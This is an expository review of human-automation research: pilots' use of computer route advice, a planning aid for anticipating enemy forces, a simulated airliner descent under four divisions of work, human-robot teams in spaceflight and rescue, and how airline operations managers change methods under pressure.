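The computer's help was valuable in the second case. Pilots on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, could pass a storm on either side. The storm looked smaller to the south, but that side had headwinds, while the north had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took 8 minutes longer. Three sketchers never displayed the winds on the map. All ten pilots in the automatic group and nine in the request group went north.

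Some of these pilots made a good choice without checking why it was good. Nine pilots in the request group chose a northern route, but only three in the group displayed the winds. Relying on the computer's search saved them effort and fuel, but it would be risky if the computer had left out something important.

### When the computer treated a forecast as certain

The third case exposed a gap of this kind, because the computer did not account for possible forecast errors. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, summer thunderstorms covered a large area and were changing unpredictably. When the limits were no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe storms in Texas, which might have grown together across the route. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer proposed a better route to the west.

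Four pilots in the automatic group took the eastern route, as did three in the request group and one sketcher.

Pilots in the automatic group explored alternatives rather than accepting the computer's route blindly. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five pilots in the sketching group and three in the request group. One pilot in the automatic group sketched a western route, saw moderate turbulence in its last third, and took the computer's eastern route instead. After the experiment, he said he would prefer the western one.

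Several other pilots in the group reasoned the same way. They used a strategy psychologists call elimination by aspects, in which a person discards an option because of one bad feature, without comparing it as a whole with the alternatives. Once these pilots had discarded the western route, they accepted the computer's suggestion by default. They showed no sign of considering that the forecast for the eastern route might be wrong.

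A pilot in the request group also found moderate turbulence on his western route, but raised the aircraft's altitude on that leg to avoid it. He chose this route but noted that he might have to change it as the weather developed.

Sketching did not always lead to a good route. One sketcher chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. He chose one fix at a time to move away from the nearest storm and never compared the whole eastern and western routes. Another sketcher flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route required. Some pilots confused the two weather displays and planned the start of the flight from the forecast instead of the current weather.

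Because of the uncertainty, one sketcher decided to start along a route far to the west while he kept looking for a better one. The route used more fuel, but he noted that Albuquerque, El Paso and Dallas were possible places to land.

The fourth case had no clearly correct answer. An isolated storm near Dallas lay between Albuquerque and New Orleans and was moving slowly northeast. The northern route was slightly shorter but broke a common rule that pilots should pass upwind of a storm. The southern route used about 2% more fuel and took 3 minutes longer. A third of the pilots thought the added safety was worth the extra fuel and time.

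Seven pilots in the automatic group chose the northern route the computer suggested, compared with five in each of the other groups. This difference could easily be due to chance. Layton and colleagues concluded that people need tools to create their own routes even when a computer suggests one, because pilots differ in how they judge the situation and what they prefer.

### Why "overreliance" explains little

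Layton and colleagues consider it shallow to say that the pilots who took the poor route relied too much on the computer, because this does not explain how the design affected the pilots' thinking.

Their clearest explanation comes from the first case. Sketchers had to build their routes one leg at a time. At one fix, they had to decide whether to turn south towards the destination or stay north of the storm for another leg. They zoomed in on the map to decide, and saw that the turn south passed close to the forecast storm. Many then considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

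Eighteen of the 20 pilots who received a route from the computer looked at the whole route on the national map and decided it was acceptable, without having to make this choice. They may have been just as willing as the sketchers to question the forecast, but nothing in their task directed them to the place where an error would matter.

Early suggestions did not consistently reduce how many alternatives pilots explored. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out routes in more than one direction.

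| Case | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Chicago area | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The automatic group explored less than the sketchers in the first two cases and more in the last two. Its higher numbers may be partly due to its pilots starting with one alternative already on the screen. Layton and colleagues found that pilots who received a suggestion in the first and third cases reasoned less, or not at all, about errors in the forecast. So a person can compare several options without examining the most important weakness.

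People can accept poor advice because they have difficulty telling it from good advice, or because they have a high threshold for rejecting advice, meaning they need strong evidence to reject it. Woods had earlier suggested using signal detection theory to separate these two causes. "Overreliance" suggests a high threshold. Layton and colleagues' explanation is closer to difficulty telling good advice from poor, because the design did not bring the relevant evidence to the pilot's attention.

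To see why the distinction matters, suppose that each piece of advice gives a person an impression of trouble, *x*, that varies according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for good advice and *d* for poor advice. A display that makes poor advice easier to recognise has a larger *d*. The person rejects the advice when *x* is greater than a threshold *c*. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

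share of poor advice rejected = Φ(*d* − *c*)

share of good advice rejected = Φ(−*c*)

With a threshold of 1.28, people reject 10% of good advice. They reject 76% of poor advice if *d* is 2, but only 39% if *d* is 1.

With a better display, people would reject 76% of poor advice while still rejecting only 10% of good advice. If a manager instead told people with the less informative display to trust the machine less, they would have to lower their threshold to 0.28 to reject as much poor advice, and would then also reject 39% of good advice. In the second flight-planning case, rejecting the computer's good route would have wasted fuel and time.

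### Limits of the pilot experiment

The evidence about poor advice comes from very few people. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues state that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but the comparison is between four pilots and one. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, a difference at least this large would occur about 30% of the time if the designs had no effect. Four pilots out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

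The evidence that the design affected pilots' choices is much stronger in the first case, where every route they chose was acceptable. The pilots' spoken comments support the proposed explanation, but Layton and colleagues developed part of it after seeing the results.

All the pilots solved the cases in the same order, so by the third case the automatic group had seen two good suggestions and had some reason to trust the next one. The sketchers had practised examining the weather along each leg. Either experience could have affected the difference between the groups. Only the third case included clearly poor advice, so the results may also depend on details of that storm and map.

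The experiment tested individual pilots, but flight crews, dispatchers and air traffic controllers normally all take part in planning. A dispatcher might have questioned the eastern route, or might have seen the same suggestion and accepted it too.

The tools are now more than 30 years old. Layton and colleagues thought the technology of their time could not fully automate this kind of planning. Designers can now build planners that account for uncertain forecasts, which would remove the weakness in the third case. But a newer planner may omit something else that matters, and its users may still discard a good option because of one bad feature. Researchers have since studied how people respond to poor advice from modern AI systems.

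### Designing for poor advice

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the usual safeguard for brittle technology. But involvement does not guarantee a good decision, since the sketcher found the poor eastern route on his own.

For this reason, Layton and colleagues reject the simple rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved. The sketchers stayed involved, but they missed tailwinds and planned longer routes. Designers instead need to work through particular situations in detail and predict what a user will look at, think about and do. They also need to test their predictions, since the first case surprised even the experiment's designers.

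They propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm. Pilots would then have to look at the weather to choose between the two, but would not have to search every possible route. They also propose a map that hides or dims every air route with more than light turbulence, leaving pilots to build a route from the rest.

The computer could also warn pilots when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or leave such routes out of its suggestions. The display should make clear whether it shows current or forecast weather. An animation of the weather over the whole flight could encourage pilots to judge the route as a whole. Flight crews and dispatchers could review each other's proposed routes.

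Layton and colleagues did not test these proposals in the experiment. They warned that people might focus on the routes a computer offers and miss a better one, or fail to notice that a suggestion is poor, so a display that offers two routes would still need to let pilots create a third.

Smith continued to work on this problem with colleagues including Emilie Roth, the first author of the study of technicians. *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Rayo, Smith and colleagues, 2017) discusses what researchers know about how people perform when a technology passes the limits of its competence, and what guidance researchers can offer designers. In later work, Smith also questions the label "compliance" and looks for explanations in people's attention, perception, memory and problem solving.

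### Planning before seeing the advice

People might judge a computer's advice better if they first worked on the problem themselves. *Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, reports that a 1997 paper found this seemed to reduce the harm from brittle suggestions in flight planning. Hayes and colleagues tested the idea in a different kind of work, with 18 participants from the US Army and Air Force.

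Hayes and colleagues built the program Weasel to help military planners anticipate an enemy's actions, because even experts sometimes overlooked possibilities or forgot to question an assumption when the situation changed. A planner enters assumptions about the enemy's forces and behaviour, and the program lists the arrangements of enemy units that fit them.

Each participant worked on three scenarios and used a different method for each. In two of the methods, participants wrote their own list before seeing Weasel's, then either chose between the two lists or revised their own. In the other method, they saw Weasel's list first. Two evaluators with army experience scored the quality of the final lists from 1 to 10.

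In one scenario, Weasel's own list omitted arrangements in which the enemy defended every possible approach, and the evaluators gave the list a very poor score.

Using Weasel improved the quality of the participants' lists overall. Less experienced participants improved significantly and came close to the experts, whose scores did not change significantly. Average quality did not fall even in the scenario where Weasel's list was incomplete.

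Some individuals failed in ways that the average does not show. Only one participant made Weasel's omission when working by hand, but more did after using the program. Hayes and colleagues give the number as three in one place and five in another. They report that three of the five were experts, so experience did not reliably prevent the error.

Four of the five had written their own lists before seeing Weasel's. Hayes and colleagues concluded that planning first did not give the protection reported in the flight-planning research. They also suggested that an incomplete list may be a less dangerous kind of poor advice than a single risky route.

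The comparison between methods is weak because two of the three methods had people plan first. If the researchers spread the methods evenly across the scenarios, 12 of the 18 participants would have planned first in the scenario with the incomplete list. Even if the order had no effect, we would expect about three of the five people who repeated the omission to be among those 12.

The change in individual answers is more concerning. If the figure of five is right, at least three of the four who planned first avoided the omission in their own lists but made it after seeing Weasel's.

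## A simulated airliner descent under four divisions of work

Experiments with advice systems show how a design affects people's thinking, but they seldom compare several divisions of the same work. In a project for NASA, researchers at Georgia Tech used a computer to simulate both a pilot and an airliner's automation flying the same descent under four divisions of work. The best division depended on what went wrong.

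This result supports the idea that crews benefit from having more than one strategy. But the simulated pilots never changed strategy during a flight, and one of the main differences depends on an assumption about what pilots fail to notice.

Pritchett first led the project that Johnson reported on, and Feigh and So Young Kim worked on it. Two journal papers followed in March 2014. *Modeling human-automation function allocation* covers the simulation method, and *Measuring human-automation function allocation* covers the metrics.

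### How the model represents work

The researchers' framework, Work Models that Compute, has three main building blocks. A resource is one fact about the situation, such as the aircraft's speed or the latest instruction from air traffic control. An action is a piece of work that reads some resources and changes others. An agent is a person or machine that carries out actions. The model describes the work separately from the agents, so a researcher can give the same action to the pilot in one flight and to the automation in the next.

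A pilot who controls the speed directly needs one action, which changes one resource, the airspeed. If the autopilot controls the speed, the pilot has to set its target. This adds a second action and a second resource, the target speed, which both count as teamwork. *Designing Human-Automation Interaction through Computational Modeling of Cognition* (Johnson, Feigh and Kim, 2011) gives an example in which the autopilot adjusts the speed every 0.02 seconds. The pilot updates the target once a minute or after a new instruction, and each update takes two seconds.

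The simulator keeps all the actions in a list, ordered by when each is next due. It runs the first action, which changes some resources and sets when that action is next due. The simulator then puts the action back in the list in order and runs whichever is now first, repeating this until the flight ends.

Some actions become more frequent as the situation develops. A pilot who plans ahead, for example, schedules the next check of the route with this rule:

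time until next check = distance to next waypoint ÷ maximum airspeed

If the maximum airspeed is 350 knots, a pilot 10 nautical miles from the waypoint will check again in 103 seconds. At 2 nautical miles, the interval is 21 seconds.

The automation carries out every action as soon as it is due. The simulated pilot can work on only a limited number of actions at once. If an important action comes up when the pilot is at the limit, a less important one has to wait or stop partway through. For example, if the limit is three and the pilot is setting the flaps, answering a controller and dialling in an altitude, a check of the route has to wait until one of these is finished. In this study, monitoring usually had the lowest priority.

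The model also includes decision actions, which select a strategy based on circumstances such as the division of work, the autopilot's current mode and the pilot's mode of control.

### Eight metrics

Feigh and Pritchett's five requirements describe what a division of work should achieve. The eight metrics assess how far a particular division suffers from problems that earlier researchers had identified:

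1. Workload is the number of actions the pilot has to perform, how long they take in total, and how often they exceed the pilot's capacity.
2. Coherency is the share of the work that consists of whole functions held by one agent.
3. Mismatch is the number of functions that the automation performs while the pilot remains responsible for the result, along with the monitoring this creates.
4. Interruption is how often the automation interrupts the pilot during a checklist or briefing.
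5. The boundary-conditions metric is how long the automation spends outside the conditions it can handle, for example when it cannot descend fast enough to reach its target.
6. Adaptation to context is how well the division suits each mode of control.
7. Stability depends on the share of the pilot's actions that come as a surprise, either because the pilot did not expect them at all or because their timing was uncertain.
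8. Mission performance covers engine thrust, time to land, and the number of air traffic restrictions the aircraft breaks.

To calculate coherency, the researchers arranged the descent as a hierarchy of 21 functions. The top level has two goals, such as landing safely. The levels below have three priorities, then six general functions, such as managing the aircraft's energy, and then ten detailed functions, such as controlling airspeed. A function counts towards coherency if one agent is assigned all of it.

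Under the most automated division, one agent or the other held each of the ten detailed functions and four of the six general ones:

coherency = (10 + 4) ÷ 21 = 67%

The pilot and the automation shared the other two general functions. For example, the automation received the controllers' instructions, but the pilot had to confirm them. Under the most manual division, the pilot also held two of the three priorities, for a total of 16 functions, or 76%.

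These percentages are useful only for comparing divisions of work within the same model. Another researcher might draw the hierarchy differently, and changing one function moves the result by almost five percentage points.

Adaptation to context is the metric closest to Feigh and Pritchett's argument about resilience, but it is the only one the researchers assessed purely by judgment. They considered what each division of work required of the pilot and asked whether a pilot in each mode would work that way. Johnson suggests that a more advanced model could measure how long pilots spend in each mode and how often they switch modes.

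*Measuring human-automation function allocation* recommends looking at all the metrics together, because a division that does well on one may do badly on another.

### The descent and its four divisions

Each simulated flight begins with a Boeing 747-400 at 31,000 feet on its way to Los Angeles. The aircraft follows a published route, with altitude and speed restrictions at named waypoints, until it is 150 feet above sea level and about to land. A normal flight lasts about 28 minutes.

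The pilot can direct the automation through two devices. One is a keypad and screen for programming the route into the flight computer. The other is a panel of dials and buttons for telling the autopilot what to do now, such as hold a heading or descend at a certain rate.

The four divisions use these devices differently:

- **Highly automated:** controllers send instructions straight to the flight computer, which manages the route and the descent. The pilot monitors it, sets the flaps and landing gear, and carries out the checklists. This was a future concept when the researchers modelled it.
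- **Mostly automated:** the flight computer still manages the route and the descent, but the pilot receives the instructions and programs them in.
- **Mixed:** the flight computer steers the route, while the pilot manages the descent by setting targets on the panel.
- **Mostly manual:** the pilot uses the panel to set the heading as well as the altitude and speed. The autopilot still holds these targets, so the pilot is not flying by hand.

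The researchers modelled three of Hollnagel's four control modes, leaving out the scrambled mode. In the opportunistic mode, the pilot monitors only the altitude and the speed of the descent. In the tactical mode, the pilot checks most of the displays at regular intervals. In the strategic mode, the pilot times these checks to anticipate changes, and also slows the aircraft slightly if permission to descend is late. The rest of the pilot's work is largely the same in all three modes.

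The researchers also limited how many actions the pilot could handle at once, to three, seven or 50. The limit of 50 was so high that it had no effect.

One scenario was a normal descent. The other three each had three variants:

- **Late descent:** the aircraft should start down about 300 seconds into the flight, but the controller does not clear it to descend until 430, 450 or 500 seconds. It still has to meet the restrictions along the route.
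- **Re-route:** the controller unexpectedly sends the aircraft directly to a waypoint farther along the route.
- **Tailwind:** an unexpected wind of 30, 50 or 80 knots pushes the aircraft along during the descent.

This makes ten versions of the descent. The researchers ran each one with every combination of three control modes and three taskload limits, which came to 90 flights for each of the four divisions of work and 360 in all.

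### Late descents and tailwinds

In the late descents, the aircraft spent much more time over 400 feet away from its planned vertical path when the flight computer managed the descent. The average was about 621 seconds under the highly automated division and 650 under the mostly automated one, compared with 435 under each of the other two. Johnson gives no unit for these averages, but the times in the scenarios are in seconds.

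Part of this deviation was unavoidable because, under every division of work, the aircraft had to stay at 31,000 feet for roughly 130 to 200 seconds after it should have started down. Excluding this wait, the aircraft still spent about 70% to 80% longer off the path when the flight computer managed the descent.

The flight computer was slower because its programmed limit on descent rate was lower than the rate the aircraft could achieve. A pilot could raise the limit through the keypad, but the researchers assumed the pilot would not notice it. When pilots managed the descent from the panel, they worked out the rate they needed and set it directly. The limit is a boundary condition that has little effect on a normal descent but matters a great deal when the clearance is late.

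The result reversed in the tailwinds. The aircraft stayed closer to the planned path when the flight computer managed the descent, because the computer kept adjusting its targets to the wind. Pilots who used the panel adjusted less often. A tactical pilot checked every 60 seconds. A strategic pilot checked every 15 seconds, or every two seconds once the aircraft was more than 50 feet off the path. The opportunistic pilot did not correct the vertical path.

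The number of broken restrictions followed the same pattern. The aircraft broke fewer in late descents when the pilot managed the descent, and fewer in tailwinds when the flight computer managed it.

These differences almost disappear in the average. Across normal descents, late descents and tailwinds combined, time off the planned path did not differ significantly between the four divisions. The researchers excluded re-routes from this comparison because a new route replaces the original path. The divisions also did not clearly differ in engine thrust or time to land. A designer who looked only at these averages might conclude that the division of work mattered little.

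A crew that could switch methods might do better than one restricted to either, using the panel when a controller delays the descent and the flight computer when the wind changes. Johnson notes that real pilots can switch, but the simulated pilots kept the same division of work throughout each flight. The simulation shows why a second strategy could be valuable, but it didn't test whether pilots would choose it in time.

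### Monitoring that pilots may not keep up

In a late descent under the two more automated divisions, where the flight computer stayed in charge, simulated pilots in the strategic mode broke significantly fewer restrictions than those in the tactical or opportunistic mode. This was probably because they slowed down while waiting for the clearance, so the aircraft had less energy to lose on the way down. When the researchers combined all four divisions, however, the difference between the modes was not significant.

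Strategic pilots did the most work under all four divisions, mainly because anticipating events meant monitoring more and adjusting the automation more often. They also met fewer surprises, since they did more of their work before an event forced them to.

The more automated divisions required the most monitoring. The table compares the four divisions on several of the metrics. Its action counts are for pilots with no effective taskload limit.

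| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherency | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions with a mismatch between responsibility and authority | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pilot actions per flight | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Interrupted procedures per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Time far from the planned vertical path in late descents (seconds) | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 |

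The count of zero mismatches for the mostly manual division depends on a generous assumption. The researchers treated the autopilot as responsible for holding the heading, airspeed and vertical speed because regulators could certify it for these basic tasks. If only people can be responsible, as Feigh and Pritchett argue elsewhere, each division has three more mismatches, but the order of the divisions stays the same.

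Opportunistic pilots dropped all the monitoring that these mismatches created. Tactical and strategic pilots dropped some of it, but only when they reached their taskload limit. A strategic pilot who can handle only three actions at once may therefore drop the checks that the strategy depends on. Overload can do the most harm in the highly automated division because it relies on the pilot to supervise three important functions.

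The researchers built this behaviour into the model by giving monitoring a low priority and leaving most of it out of the opportunistic mode. None of the scenarios included an automation fault. The simulation therefore shows which checks a busy pilot might drop, but not how often a dropped check would lead to an accident.

Of the two devices for directing the automation, the keypad suits strategic control because it lets the pilot look ahead and revise the route before the aircraft gets there. The panel is better suited to tactical control because it has established modes and targets for the present stage of the flight.

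Neither device suits opportunistic control. A pilot who reacts to whatever is most prominent needs the most important information to be easy to see, but in the cockpit the researchers modelled, it was spread across several displays. A pilot under pressure might miss something important because it was on a different screen.

The researchers drew these conclusions from examining the cockpit while they built the model, and did not test real pilots. If they are right, a highly automated division of work requires patient programming and checking when a sudden change may leave the pilot unable to do either.

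### Advantages of more automation

Other results favour the more automated divisions. The automation interrupted about one checklist or briefing per flight under the two more manual divisions, and about one every five flights under the two more automated ones. The extra interruptions seem to have come mainly from a message to slow down, which appeared when the aircraft was 10 knots above its planned speed. This happened more often when the pilot managed the descent.

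The simulation probably understates the harm these interruptions would do, because simulated pilots always resumed a checklist at the right place, which real pilots sometimes fail to do.

The aircraft also held the commanded speed slightly better under the two more automated divisions. It spent an average of about 147 seconds well above or below this speed, compared with about 160 seconds under the two more manual divisions. Every flight included some of this deviation because the aircraft needs time to reach each new target speed.

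The mixed division created the most work, although it was not the most manual. The pilot had to set the descent targets and also watch how the flight computer steered the route. This took an average of 902 actions per flight, significantly more than under either of the more automated divisions. A pilot may have more to do when a machine handles half of a closely connected job than when it handles all or very little of it.

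Automation did not clearly reduce the total time the pilot spent working. The pilot's actions took less time under the highly automated division than under the mixed one, but not significantly less than under the mostly manual one. The pilot mostly monitored the flight instead of setting targets. The amount of work varied so much from flight to flight that the comparison with the mostly manual division could have missed a real difference.

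Planning ahead sometimes hurt performance. In the tailwinds, strategic pilots did best under the mixed division, as the researchers expected, but worst under the mostly manual one. Johnson suggests that the wind made the aircraft reach its next altitude early, so it had to level off and wait for clearance to continue. By the time the clearance came, the aircraft was too close to the next waypoint to meet the restriction there. The simulated controller gave each clearance at a fixed time, whereas a real one might have noticed the early arrival and responded.

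The re-routes created less extra work than the researchers expected. Pilots had to reprogram the flight computer under three of the four divisions, but the shortcut also took the aircraft past fewer waypoints, which meant fewer checks. The sudden spike in work that Feigh and Pritchett warn about could still have occurred, because a total for the whole flight may not show a brief increase.

### How the model's assumptions affect the results

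The longer deviations in late descents depend heavily on the assumption that pilots do not notice the programmed limit. Suppose that a share *s* of pilots notice it, raise it, and then do as well as those who use the panel. The average deviation under the two more automated divisions, in seconds, would be about

635 − 200*s*

If half the pilots noticed, the average would fall to 535 seconds, and if all of them did, the difference would disappear. Reprogramming takes time, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. The researchers set *s* to zero, so the simulation doesn't estimate it.

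Some evidence suggests that real pilots have similar difficulties. *Automation Vulnerabilities* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports that some pilots told a US working group they sometimes struggled to get back to the best path using only the automation's modes after a controller suddenly changed their planned path. *Effects of Modes of Cockpit Automation* (Gil et al., 2012) mentions a crash in which the pilots had deleted waypoints from a programmed route without knowing that this switched off the automation's control of the vertical path. Both accounts make it plausible that pilots would miss a programmed limit, but neither shows how often.

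One of the boundary-conditions measures, how long the aircraft would have needed to descend faster than its limit allowed, used different limits for different divisions. For the two more automated divisions, the limit was the rate programmed into the flight computer. For the other two, it was the higher rate that the aircraft could physically achieve. The time averaged about 172 and 177 seconds under the more automated divisions, 109 under the mixed one and 74 under the mostly manual one. Some of this gap comes from the choice of limit, since even a normal descent sometimes required more than the programmed rate. Time off the planned path is a fairer comparison because every division had the same path.

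The fixed control modes are a more basic problem for a study of resilience. A real pilot might begin a late descent in strategic control and become opportunistic as the next restriction approaches. A simulated strategic pilot stays strategic however little time is left, so the results may overstate how much careful planning helps in an emergency.

The simulation also cannot include a situation that its designers did not foresee. Johnson acknowledges that entirely unpredicted events were difficult to model, because someone has to write the simulated pilot's response in advance. Even a late clearance is an event that the programmer has planned for. The results are therefore better evidence about robustness to known disturbances than about graceful extensibility, Woods's term for stretching to meet a surprise.

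Statistical tests mean less here than in an experiment with people, because the 360 flights are combinations of settings that the researchers chose, not a random sample of pilots or descents. A significant result shows that a difference was large compared with the variation across those settings, but not how likely it is to appear on real flights.

The researchers considered a metric validated if it detected the problems that earlier studies had described. This is a reasonable but weak first check, because they built the model with those problems in mind. Johnson recommends comparing the results with real operations or with experiments in which people fly a simulator.

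### Astronauts working with robots

Martijn IJtsma, an aerospace engineer who wrote his thesis under Pritchett, applied the method to space operations. In *Work Dynamics of Task Work and Teamwork in Function Allocation*, IJtsma, Ma and colleagues (2017) simulated repairs outside a spacecraft to look for problems with shared tools, communication delays and actions that have to wait for one another.

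In *Analysis of Work Dynamics for Objective Function Allocation in Manned Spaceflight Operations*, IJtsma, Ma and colleagues (2019) drew up six ways to divide work among a team of two astronauts, a robotic arm, two humanoid robots and mission control on Earth. They thought current technology could reasonably support two of the six.

An astronaut who is responsible for a robot's work has to supervise it. The astronaut might give it commands beforehand, control or watch it while it works, or check the result afterwards. Delegating a job saves the astronaut time only if

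*t*<sub>command</sub> + *t*<sub>watch</sub> + *t*<sub>check</sub> < *t*<sub>do</sub>

where *t*<sub>do</sub> is how long the astronaut would take to do the job alone. Suppose a repair takes an astronaut 20 minutes and a robot 35. An astronaut who has to watch the robot throughout loses 15 minutes by delegating. One who spends three minutes giving commands and four checking the result saves 13. This explains IJtsma's finding that robots could cost astronauts time on a spacewalk.

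A later, more detailed version of the repair case shows how much the form of supervision can matter. Two astronauts, a robotic arm, a humanoid robot and a free-flying robot inspected and repaired panels, filters and wiring. The first division gave each agent whole functions, such as all the inspections or all the filter replacements. The job took 86 minutes because the astronaut outside the spacecraft had to stop inspecting to control and watch a robot as it replaced a panel. Others on the team then had to wait for the remaining inspections.

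The researchers kept the same division but let the astronaut give this robot commands in advance and check its work afterwards. The job then took 63 minutes.

They also tried two other divisions with the original form of supervision. The first assigned tasks that used the same tools or information to the same agent as far as possible, and took 81 minutes. The second let agents work in parallel and took 71 minutes, but required the most exchanges of tools and information. Changing how one astronaut supervised one robot therefore saved more time than either of these divisions.

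Checking afterwards can leave a mistake hidden until the robot has finished, so a designer who wants to save those 23 minutes needs to know whether the astronaut could still correct it then. Researchers have since extended the framework to include robot failures and the work of resolving them.

In his thesis, *Computational simulation of adaptation of work strategies in human-robot teams*, IJtsma (2019) argues that designers should make room for different strategies from the start. His method identifies the strategies a team could use and then simulates them. Two case studies from space operations show that both the division of work and the form of supervision can limit which strategies are available. In *Simulating Human-Robot Teamwork Dynamics for Evaluation of Work Strategies in Human-Robot Teams*, IJtsma, Ye and colleagues (2019) compared two strategies for a team of people and a rover.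 Comparing strategies brings the method closer to Feigh and Pritchett's argument than it was in the airliner study, which compared divisions of work but did not set out to list the strategies each one allowed.

### Exploring strategies for a rescue robot

IJtsma now leads research on human-robot teams at Ohio State University. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2025) presents a successor that uses the same simulation engine. IJtsma and Hargis intend it for exploring early designs and do not claim that it predicts how a real team will perform.

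They applied it to a ground robot that a remote operator helps steer through a disaster site. The robot drives and monitors its own battery and temperature, while the operator points the camera. Either can find obstacles, work out the robot's position or plan its path.

IJtsma and Hargis represent the work as a network that links each function to the information it uses and produces. They then calculate modularity, which measures how much the links fall within agents' roles rather than between them. Higher modularity should mean less coordination. Modularity is a finer measure than the coherency percentage because it accounts for how closely functions depend on one another.

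If the roles followed the natural clusters in the network exactly, modularity would be 0.285. With the fixed functions in this design, the best possible value was 0.082, which occurred when the operator found obstacles and worked out the robot's position, whether or not the operator also planned the path. The worst value was −0.163, when the operator planned the path but depended on the robot for information about its position and the obstacles ahead. These figures are estimates from the structure of the work and don't measure how hard operators found it.

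The simulation can also represent different strategies by changing how recent the information for each function must be. If the information is too old, the simulator first runs the function that updates it, working back through the network as far as necessary. An operator with time to plan might enter several waypoints at once so that the robot can drive for a while without new instructions. An operator who expects the ground to shift might enter one waypoint at a time and check the camera before each move, which takes more coordination but makes it easier to change course.

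A designer can use such comparisons to see whether a robot supports both ways of working. Time pressure and uncertainty are common in disaster response, and IJtsma's laboratory at Ohio State University argues in *Human-Robot Teaming* that designers need to support tactical and opportunistic control explicitly. The airliner study had found no cockpit device that suited a pilot in opportunistic control.

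## Airline operations centres and emergency departments: changing methods under pressure

The simulated airline pilots divided the work the same way for a whole flight, but people in real control rooms change methods during a shift. Karen Feigh observed this in the operations centres where airline managers reschedule disrupted flights. Researchers have observed similar changes in emergency departments, where one unit's new method can create work for another.

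### Quiet days and bad days at an airline

*Airline Command and Control* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2007) draws on more than 80 hours of observation at four US airlines. The observer sat with managers while they worked and asked questions, like an apprentice.

When a storm affected a whole region, managers usually had hours to gather information and discuss several solutions, but they might learn of a problem with a single flight at the last minute, with little time to look anything up. The same manager worked differently depending on how many problems were open at once and how many spare aircraft and crews the airline had.

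Feigh (2007), in *Contextual Inquiry of a Major US Airline Systems Operation Center*, describes one such change. The airline had about 700 aircraft and four coordinators on duty, each looking after about 230 flights in a shift. To replace an aircraft that had broken down, a coordinator needed to know which others were really free, but only the maintenance schedulers, who worked in another state, had this information.

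On quiet days, the coordinators and maintenance schedulers negotiated each swap by phone, and the schedulers could reject a plan that upset their own. On badly disrupted days, the coordinators decided largely without them. The schedulers had to work with the new routes and called only when a change was essential.

The coordinators stopped consulting maintenance, which saved them time but made maintenance harder to plan. Feigh believes they stopped because each swap took so much negotiation. They were adapting to a lack of time, not to a failure of automation.

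Feigh also spent 35 hours at a much smaller airline, as described in *Contextual Inquiry of a 50 Aircraft Regional Airline Systems Operation Center* (2007). During one busy departure period, the printers at all the gates stopped working. Several aircraft could not legally leave without their final paperwork. The shift manager, the customer service manager and a dispatcher all began working on the problem.

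Then another dispatcher called in sick. The shift manager began looking for cover and left the printer problem to the customer service manager, who struggled to reach the gate agents by phone. All the aircraft left within 30 minutes of their scheduled times. It turned out that a passenger had plugged an appliance into a socket in the waiting area and overloaded the printer server's circuit.

The staff coped by dividing the work differently, and some routine work suffered. The shift manager was supposed to email colleagues about every routing change, but had little time to do so promptly while handling several problems.

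### Tools that managers avoided or put up with

Airlines had installed software that searches for the best way to recover from a disruption. Feigh and Pritchett report that managers rarely used it, and disregarded its results partly because they did not understand how it worked. Feigh and Pritchett do not give figures for how often managers used each tool.

Most of the tools helped only with large problems that took a long time to resolve. In *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, Feigh and Pritchett add that the software needed information that managers might not have, or might have only in a form that was hard to enter. A manager with ten minutes to save one flight could spend most of that time entering the problem into the computer. Kirlik's pilots left their autopilot off for a similar reason.

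Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens (2015), in *Assessing the structure of non-routine decision processes in airline operations control*, criticise research on airline operations control software for ignoring how people in operations centres make decisions.

Staff did use optimisation software when it suited the job. When bad weather reduces the number of aircraft that can land at an airport, US air traffic authorities allot landing slots to each airline. At the large airline, a separate group of coordinators used one program to swap flights between these slots and another to look for swaps that suited crews or connecting passengers. There were usually few possible swaps, and the programs already had most of the data. The coordinators who handled aircraft swaps saw little need for more automation, but were open to a tool to help them choose which flights to cancel before severe weather.

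People sometimes keep using a tool that forces them through a fixed sequence. Dispatchers at the smaller airline often had to complete five to seven steps in a row for each flight, opening a window for each step and closing it before they could open the next. Feigh found that they had thoroughly adapted to the extra work. They may have had no practical alternative, since this was their main tool for planning flights. By contrast, the customer service manager had other ways to get information from the reservation system, and avoided its cumbersome interface when he could.

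### Tools built for different control modes

Because managers' methods changed so much, Feigh and Pritchett proposed a support system with a different display for each of three control modes. They left out the scrambled mode, in which people have no plan that a tool could support.

For a manager in strategic control, the system would compare many solutions and let the manager weight each consideration. For example, plan A might delay 200 passengers and disrupt two aircraft, while plan B delays 120 passengers and disrupts six. If the manager counts a disrupted aircraft as equivalent to 15 delayed passengers, A scores 230 and B scores 210, so B is better because its score is lower. If the manager raises the weight to 25, A scores 250 and B scores 270, so A is better. Choosing the weights takes thought, so this kind of comparison suits someone with time.

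The system would help a manager in tactical control follow a familiar procedure, check the solution, and warn when the procedure no longer applied. For a manager in opportunistic control, it might highlight the flight in most trouble and offer a single button to delay or cancel it. It would then warn them if the solution failed on any of a few important measures.

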